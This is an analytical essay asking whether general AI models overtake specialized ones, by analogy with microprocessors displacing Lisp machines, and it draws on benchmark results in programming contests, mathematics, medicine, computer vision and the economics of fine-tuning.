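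Even the slowest of these rates is faster than that of microprocessors at their best. But they all describe progress on broad tests or on subjects such as science and mathematics. A model that rapidly gets better at mathematics may improve much more slowly at reading X-rays or predicting protein shapes. Even general models are somewhat uneven. Ho and colleagues found that several of Anthropic's Claude models did better at programming than their overall ability predicted, and worse on a test that involves images. Whether general progress extends to specialists' tasks therefore needs to be checked in each field.

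#### Do specialists improve too?

The estimate of 1.3 years also assumes that the specialist does not improve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to think that small developers have at least improved more slowly. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small model to measure what each contributed, and found that together they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Even after including other improvements from the research literature, they estimated that the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

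Most of the remaining gain appeared only at larger scale. The biggest single change was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM to reach an easy target, but 29 times less to reach a harder one. The largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the results for large models are extrapolations.

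A 22,000-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.5-fold a year, and a 100-fold gain is about 1.5-fold a year. If general models improved at the faster rate, a specialist with a tenfold lead would lose it in 2.5 years if it stood still, or keep it for up to 4.7 years if it improved at the slower rate. This supports the idea that large developers pull ahead, but more slowly than the simple calculation implies.

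Small models may also have improved slowly because few well-funded developers were trying to improve them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers who could not get more computing power might find algorithms that make better and better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

### Specialists can build on general models

A Lisp machine company couldn't add circuits for checking data types to Intel's newest processor. It had to design its own processor and pay the full fixed cost again. By contrast, a company with good medical data can fine-tune a new general AI model, which means training it further on data from one field. When a better general model comes out, the company can fine-tune that one instead.

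The most serious problem for the analogy is that a specialist model may improve as fast as the general model it comes from, in which case the formula gives it a permanent lead. In practice the lead may still shrink, because the specialist's extra data may add little to a better general model, but the specialist does not fall behind merely because its maker is small.

When Thinking Machines adopted commodity processors for the CM-5, its rivals could do the same, and it came to depend on its supplier's schedule. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model faces the same two problems. Specialist products could therefore survive even if many of the companies that make them do not.

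Fine-tuning also requires access to a good general model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) assumes in its main calculations that all developers share in efficiency gains, but notes that leading companies may keep some innovations to themselves. If the best models are closed, a specialist must either start from a weaker open-weight model or accept whatever fine-tuning a closed model's owner allows.

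Some tasks may also have no suitable general model to start from. A language model's training already covers a lot that is useful for legal work, but the model is a less obvious starting point for predicting a protein's shape. AlphaFold's designers chose both the network and the training to fit that task.

### The cost of running a large model

Intel had to manufacture every chip it sold, while an AI developer can copy a finished model almost for free. But a large model usually needs more computing power for each answer than a small one, so a small specialist model can be worth making even if a general model gives equally good answers.

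Suppose a general model does a task for 1 cent and a specialist does it equally well for 0.1 cent, but the specialist costs $90,000 to make. A company with 10 million such tasks a year would recover the $90,000 in one year if prices stayed the same. Now suppose the general model's cost falls steadily by a factor of 3.2 a year, while the specialist's stays at 0.1 cent. After two years the general model is just as cheap, and the company has saved only about $57,000. It would have needed nearly 16 million tasks a year to break even.

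Specialized chips faced the same problem when microprocessors were improving quickly. A company with a billion tasks a year would still make a large profit on the specialist model, so small specialist models have their best chance in routine work that customers need in very high volume.

Prices have sometimes fallen much faster than in this example. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites a finding that the cost of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on one standard test fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. That is about 17-fold a year, which would eliminate a tenfold cost advantage in ten months. Makers of specialized models can benefit from the same trend by fine-tuning the newer, cheaper models.

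General models can also use only part of their network for each input, a design called mixture of experts. Drexler cites research in which this design increased a model's capacity 100 to 1,000 times with little extra computing. Goldfeder and colleagues treat it as evidence for specialization, because different parts of the network handle different inputs. But the customer still buys one general product, and the design makes that product cheaper to run.

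### General models on specialized chips

General-purpose microprocessors displaced Lisp machines, but general AI models run mostly on GPUs and TPUs, which are specialized hardware. If general models displace specialized ones, they will have done so with the help of that hardware.

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled the networks' large matrix multiplications badly, while GPUs happened to do them well. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

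Chipmakers then designed new hardware around the methods that had succeeded. Hooker points out that a new chip pays off only if people use it for more than three years, so designers concentrate on established types of network. Capsule networks, an unusual design for recognizing images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs. Researchers who want to try something similar start at a disadvantage, even if their idea is good.

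This is a good reason not to assume that today's general models use the best possible methods, but a weaker reason to expect specialist models to do better, because many of those are also neural networks and run well on the same chips. Unusual methods are at a disadvantage whether the resulting model would be general or specialized.

Specialized chips also make it hard to draw a simple rule from the history. In the 1990s, buyers got flexibility from a general-purpose processor by running a different program for each job. With AI, much of the flexibility is in the trained model, so the hardware can be more specialized. Anyone predicting that "general-purpose technology wins" has to specify whether they mean the chip, the model or the finished product.

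### A few general systems or many narrow ones?

Whether the pattern holds for AI matters for risk because it affects who controls the most capable systems and how others can check them. If a few general models handled most tasks, a handful of companies would have a great deal of power, and a fault in one model could affect millions of users at once. But regulators would have only a few developers to watch.

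Drexler thought a world of separate services would be easier to manage. Developers could thoroughly test a stable product with a limited job before releasing it, and nobody would need to build a single agent with open-ended goals to get the benefits of advanced AI. But he did not think such a world would be safe, because criminals and hostile governments could misuse the services, and the services could make dangerous agents easier to build.

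If most specialized models are fine-tuned versions of a few general models, the market could look diverse while many products share the same hidden faults. A hospital that used one model to check another's work would get less protection than it expected if both came from the same general model.

Specialized AI systems may also have broad capabilities when they work together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a possible "patchwork AGI", in which artificial general intelligence comes from many AI agents with different skills that pass work to one another. For example, a group of agents might produce a detailed financial report that none of them could produce alone, and standard ways for agents to communicate make such groups easier to set up. Evaluators who tested each agent separately could miss a dangerous ability that appeared only when the agents worked together.

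## Have general AI models overtaken specialized ones?

By late 2026, general models had produced the most important AI results in mathematics and beat specialized models on several tests of medical and scientific knowledge. They were still far behind at some tasks that require precision, such as restoring damaged photographs or distinguishing cell types. Small models fine-tuned for one field sometimes matched the best general models on that field's questions while using little computing.

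A lead is harder to measure in models than in chips. A processor that finishes a job in half the time is twice as fast, but a model that scores 80% isn't twice as good as one that scores 40%, so these scores can't be used in the formula for how long a lead lasts. Scores also depend on how testers word the questions and how many attempts they allow. Most specialized language models started out as general ones, which makes them harder to classify than a Lisp machine.

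### Finance and medicine in 2023

BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter language model trained for the financial industry, came out in March 2023. According to *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), it significantly outperformed existing models on financial tasks. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4, which had no special training in finance. The evidence that spring was mixed, although people often say BloombergGPT became obsolete within weeks. General models did well on a wide range of language tasks but failed at others, and researchers did not yet know how well they could analyze financial text.

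The result was clearer in medicine. Google made Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning its general model PaLM for medical questions, and then used elaborate prompts with expert-written examples. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) tested GPT-4, with no extra medical training, on the same kinds of questions. Using a set of prompting techniques called Medprompt, GPT-4 beat Med-PaLM 2 "by large margins."

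GPT-4 may have been a better model than PaLM to begin with, in which case Google's fine-tuning helped, but not enough for PaLM to match GPT-4. A fine-tuned GPT-4 might have done better still.

Later comparisons have the same weakness. The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* reports a study in *Nature Medicine* in which general models such as Claude and Gemini outperformed dedicated medical tools. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning that uses images and text, 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four science models averaged 25.0%. One science model scored 29.0%, higher than several mid-ranking general models. The test did not control for model size or training.

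### Competitive programming

OpenAI made a cleaner comparison, because both models came from the same company and the same line of research. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students, with six problems worth 100 points each. In 2024 OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi, a version of its general model o1 with extra training on programming. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains the strategy that its engineers designed for the contest:

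1. Split each problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately.
2. Generate 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. Run the programs on 256 random test inputs, and group those that give identical outputs.
4. Rank the groups, partly with a scoring function learned from data, and submit up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit as for human contestants.

The system scored 213 points, about average for the contest. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156.

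OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, with no contest-specific strategy. It generated about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing to generate. These scored 395.64 points, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had learned to check its work by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its answers with those of a faster one.

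On Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra training and the hand-designed strategy raised this to 2214 for o1-ioi, but o3 reached 2724 without them. One generation of general progress therefore raised the rating about twice as much as the specialization did.

But o3 was newer and had much more training, so this resembles NASA's test of a 1985 Symbolics against a 1987 Sun workstation. The o3 comparison doesn't show that specializing o3 would have been pointless.

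Nvidia's work on the same contest suggests that specialization still helps newer models. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two general models on contest problems. They also built GenCorrect, which generates up to 200 programs, submits ten that differ from each other, and uses the scores to guide the next round. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions. The table gives points out of 600 at IOI 2025, where a gold medal required 438.3.

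| Model | Before fine-tuning, one attempt | After fine-tuning, one attempt | After fine-tuning, with GenCorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano (30 billion parameters) | 130 | 291 | 468 |
| Ultra (550 billion parameters) | 273 | 304 | 502 |

Fine-tuning more than doubled the small model's score but added only 31 points to the large model's. GenCorrect, the procedure around the model, added about 200 points to the large model's score, which was most of its improvement. An earlier Nvidia paper, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It reports reaching the gold threshold with gpt-oss-120b, a general open-weight model, by improving how programs were chosen for submission.

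On single attempts at IOI 2025, the general model GLM 5.2 scored 66.0%, compared with 50.7% for the fine-tuned Ultra. Ficek and colleagues did not report how GLM 5.2 scored with GenCorrect. The general model would have been the better choice for a buyer who wanted the best single answer, but a team trying to win the contest had good reason to specialize.

The Nvidia team prepared a version of Ultra solely for IOI 2026 and ran it during the contest, with the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the students. It scored 535.4 points, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant.

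### From olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The systems then took two to three days to solve four of the six problems. They scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal.

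A year later, an advanced version of the general model Gemini Deep Think solved five problems and scored 35 points, a gold medal result. It read the problems in ordinary English and finished within the students' 4.5-hour limit. OpenAI reached the same score with what it describes as a general-purpose reasoning model.

The scores come from different exams, so the 7-point difference is only a rough measure of progress. The change in method is better evidence, because DeepMind no longer needed a translator or days of computing. But DeepMind had prepared Gemini for the contest. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes how the company trained this version on extra data about solving problems and proving theorems, supplied a collection of good solutions, and added hints on how to approach olympiad problems. OpenAI's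 effort came from a team devoted to mathematics, and one member told Scientific American that they had made a "mad dash" to be ready.

In 2026 the olympiad stopped being useful for ranking the best models. According to *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026), the first model with a perfect score of 42 came from RedNote, a Chinese social media company. Anthropic's general model Claude Opus 5 also got a perfect score.

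#### Research problems

Research mathematics is a harder test because nobody knows the answers in advance. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements in which it grows at least as fast as *n* raised to a fixed power greater than 1, and a mathematician later showed that this power could be 1.014. OpenAI (2026) writes that this was a general-purpose reasoning model, which it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem in particular.

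In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The results came from an early version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI soon released as a product for programming, office work and using a computer. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* puts the computing cost of the ten solutions at about $2,000. It also reports that Claude Fable, a general model already on sale, reproduced roughly half of them within a day from a generic prompt. OpenAI had failed on other major problems but didn't disclose how many, so outsiders can't calculate the success rate.

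The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. In August Anthropic announced that a research version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the figure to 67.2%. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof made with Claude.

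*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects accounts of a proof that consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code and that the Lean community confirmed the next day. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

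These results show that a model can do first-rate mathematics without being specialized for it. They are weaker evidence that a specialized system would have done worse, because nobody ran a comparable one on the same problems. Investors still see room for specialized systems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) names four startups that concentrate on mathematics: Harmonic, Logical Intelligence, Axiom Math and Math Inc.

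### Where specialists still see better

The widest direct comparison of general and specialized models is in computer vision. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six general models on 34 visual abilities in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra was the best of the six on nearly every ability. The table compares it with models designed for each task. Higher scores are better except in the last row.

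| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in a picture | 89.1 | 78.4 |
| Outlining objects | 81.3 | 77.0 |
| Locating structures in 3D medical scans | 73.9 | 59.4 |
| Outlining objects throughout a video | 84.5 | 91.0 |
| Locating the joints of a human body | 75.2 | 83.6 |
| Locating findings in 2D medical images | 61.5 | 81.8 |
| Identifying cells and tissue under a microscope | 23.8 | 57.1 |
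| Locating objects in satellite images | 26.4 | 75.5 |
| Restoring damaged images (decibels) | 17.7 | 30.7 |
| 3D reconstruction (error) | 1.40 | 0.61 |

Astra did well at recognizing what was in a picture and poorly at measuring or reproducing the picture exactly. In pathology, for example, it could find and outline a cell nucleus but often couldn't name its type. In image restoration, the 13-decibel difference means the general model's squared error was about 20 times as large as the specialized model's.

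To restore a dark photograph of a bowling alley, Astra wrote instructions for an image-generating model. The resulting picture was bright and convincing, but it showed five pins instead of four, added pins to an empty lane, and changed the text on a banner. MIRAGE, the specialized model, kept these details right. Such errors might not matter in a holiday photo, but an extra spot on a medical scan would matter to a doctor.

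Some of the general model's wins are less impressive than they look. The specialized model that Astra beat on 3D medical scans was built on Llama 2, a language model from 2023. In several other categories, which the table leaves out, the reference score came from an older general model. Astra beat the reference model 73.8 to 46.5 at finding a described object in a 3D scene, but humans score 95.0.

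General models also differed greatly from each other at finding objects, with scores ranging from 31.1 for Claude Fable 5 to 89.1 for Astra. A buyer in September 2026 could therefore have replaced a specialized object detector with Astra or Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, but not with Fable 5. Progress by general models on a task can mean that only one or two developers worked on it.

### Specialists as tools

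A general model that can use specialized models doesn't have to match them. Rasheed and colleagues found that specialized models for locating objects could substantially improve a general model's work on satellite images. Models that outline individual objects help with counting, and models that estimate depth help with judging distances. Specialized models used this way resemble the accelerators that work beside general-purpose processors.

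Tools can also be a cheaper way to improve a result than longer reasoning. In the tests where Rasheed and colleagues measured cost, letting Astra use tools raised the cost by 4–20%. Making it reason longer raised the cost by as much as 13 times, sometimes for only a small gain.

The recent results in mathematics partly depend on the same arrangement. Claude wrote the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Lean, a program that only checks formal reasoning, verified it. Without that check, nobody could have trusted a proof of 17 million lines. Lean does not need to become more general, and a general model that tried to check proofs by reading them would be slower and less reliable.

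Chess engines are in a similar position. The rules of chess are fixed, and an ordinary phone can run a program that no human can beat. Developers of general models would gain little by training a huge language model to play as well as that program, because the model can run the program at almost no cost.

Specialized models probably also lead in protein structure prediction and weather forecasting. AlphaFold predicts the position of each atom, and a weather model predicts temperatures, winds and pressures across a grid. General models handled this kind of precise numerical output badly in the vision tests. Direct evidence is scarce, however, because developers usually test these systems against other specialized models or physics-based programs. A general model can still plan a biologist's experiment, run AlphaFold and explain the result.

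### Small models trained for one field

Fine-tuned language models can do well against much larger general ones. On *FrontierMat* (2026), a set of difficult problems in materials research, an open-weight Qwen model with 35 billion parameters scored 36.7%. After training on materials science it scored 55.4%, the highest of any model. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% (margin of error 48.9% to 58.4%), so the two were effectively level. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.3%.

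*FrontierMat* also introduced the fine-tuned model, which could have given the model an advantage if its training resembled the test. But fine-tuning raised Qwen's score by almost 19 points, so even if the true gain were considerably smaller, the fine-tuned model would still be far better than the original.

*Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) describes a model with only 14 billion parameters, trained on about 20,000 verified facts, each linking two neuroscience concepts. On questions that required connecting three facts in a row, it scored 90.7%, against 86.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On questions that required five, it scored 88.0% against 82.2%. Gemini had no special preparation, and the paper acknowledges that similar training would probably have improved it too.

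Three years after BloombergGPT, the hedge fund Bridgewater and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company unrelated to Thinking Machines Corporation, which made the Connection Machine, fine-tuned an open model for financial analysis. It outperformed leading commercial models, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI, Claude и Gemini уступили специализированной модели в финансовом анализе* (Darth Sahara, 2026). Unlike BloombergGPT, it started from a general model that someone else had already paid to train.

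The general model that a specialized model is built on can matter more than the specialized model's extra training. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026) tested several general models on the same 204 written questions. Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters scored 9%, a newer Gemma with 31 billion parameters scored 43%, and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. An astronomy model built on that Gemma 3 would need to gain 34 percentage points from fine-tuning to match the newer Gemma without fine-tuning.

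### The best model or the cheapest?

A specialized model can be the better purchase even when a general one performs better, because it can cost much less to run. Nvidia's smaller programming model, Nano, uses 3 billion of its parameters for each word or part of a word, while the larger one, Ultra, uses 55 billion. The amount of computing is roughly proportional to this number, so Nano needs about an eighteenth as much per word. On single attempts at IOI 2025, the fine-tuned Nano scored 48.5%, slightly above the unmodified Ultra's 45.5%.

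If the general model's cost fell by a factor of 3.2 a year and the small model's stayed the same, an 18-fold cost advantage would last two and a half years. If the general model's cost fell sixfold a year, the advantage would last about 19 months. The small model's maker can extend the advantage by fine-tuning a newer small model, but has to pay for the training again. Nvidia trained Nano on three passes through 1.2 million worked solutions, which it generated with a general model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

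Spending more on a larger model adds the last few points to test scores. Ficek and colleagues found that Ultra outscored Nano on all three of their tests despite much less training, and its lead grew when both models could make many attempts. They conclude that a team that doesn't mind the running cost may do better to adapt a strong large model lightly than to train a small one intensively.

For much routine work, though, customers do care about price. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already do not justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale. A company that sorts millions of similar invoices has little use for a model that can also prove theorems. Once a small model sorts them accurately enough, a better one is worth little extra.

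Switching among top general models saves much less. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) calculated the effect of sending each of 14 benchmarks to the most suitable model. GPT-5.6 Sol alone averaged 97.6% of the best score on each benchmark. Always choosing the best model would raise this to 100%, and choosing the cheapest model within a point of the best would cost only 5% less than always choosing the best. But these are hard tests on which the leader often wins by a wide margin. A small model is much more likely to be good enough for routine work.

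### Is a fine-tuned model general or specialized?

The score between general and specialized models depends heavily on how fine-tuned models are classified. A fine-tuned model could count as specialized because it was trained for one field, or as general because most of its ability comes from a general model. The table applies both rules to nine of the comparisons. "No contest" means both sides fall into the same category.

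| Comparison | Better result | Fine-tuned counts as specialized | Fine-tuned counts as general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, 2023 | GPT-4 over Med-PaLM 2 | General | No contest |
| IOI 2024 problems | o3 over o1-ioi | General | No contest |
| IOI 2025, one attempt | GLM 5.2 over fine-tuned Ultra | General | No contest |
| Neuroscience, 2026 | Fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model over Gemini 3.1 Pro | Specialist | No contest |
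| Financial analysis, 2026 | Fine-tuned open model over commercial models | Specialist | No contest |
| Materials science, 2026 | Fine-tuned Qwen level with GPT-6 Astra | Draw | No contest |
| Mathematical olympiad, 2024 and 2025 | Gemini Deep Think over AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | No contest | General |
| Image restoration, 2026 | MIRAGE over GPT-6 Astra | Specialist | Specialist |
| Cells and tissue, 2026 | Microscopy model over GPT-6 Astra | Specialist | Specialist |

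Specialized models lead general ones 4–3, with one draw, under the first rule and 2–1 under the second, which excludes two-thirds of the comparisons. The olympiad counts as a win for general models only under the second rule, because DeepMind gave Gemini extra training in mathematics.

These nine are not a fair sample of everything people use AI for, so the totals are weak evidence about which kind usually wins. Whether a fine-tuned model should count as specialized or general depends on the question. A hospital deciding whether to pay for training on medical data should count it as specialized, but someone who wants to know whether a few companies will supply the technology underneath most AI products should count it as general.

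### Did the conditions from hardware predict the winners?

The condition that applied best was the general product's rate of improvement. In programming and mathematics, general models improved so quickly that specialized models kept their lead for a year or less, a problem similar to the one Lisp machine companies faced. The specialized o1-ioi was rated 541 points above ordinary o1, a large gap by human standards, but that lead disappeared with the next model.

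Progress on other tasks is harder to judge from one round of tests, although the spread of scores gives a clue. On object detection, two general models scored far higher than the rest and beat the specialist. On microscope images, all six general models scored between 14.1 and 23.8, against the specialist's 57.1, so no developer seems to have made a serious advance there yet. The task may be unusually hard for general models, or perhaps nobody has tried very hard, which would be much easier to fix.

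The number of users helps explain which tasks developers work on. Far more people pay for help with programming than for identifying cell nuclei, so the money to improve general models goes mostly to programming. John McCalpin made a similar argument about memory bandwidth in the killer micros debate. But the number of users doesn't explain image restoration, which plenty of people would pay for. General models probably struggle there because image generators learn to make pictures look right, and a picture can look right even with a bowling pin that wasn't in the original scene.

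A stable task protects a specialized system less reliably than Anton's long lead might suggest. The rules of proof change even less than the laws of motion, yet general models overtook DeepMind's first olympiad systems within a year. Anton's users wanted one particular calculation, but a proof can take any valid route, and a general model can draw on ideas from distant fields to find one. Lean kept its specialized role in checking proofs because that part of the work was fixed.

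The hardware pattern fails most clearly in small fields. Symbolics failed because it had too few customers to pay for keeping up with mass-market products. Materials science and neuroscience are also small markets, yet fine-tuned models in both fields matched or beat leading general models in 2026. Their makers could manage with a small market because they paid only for the last stage of training.
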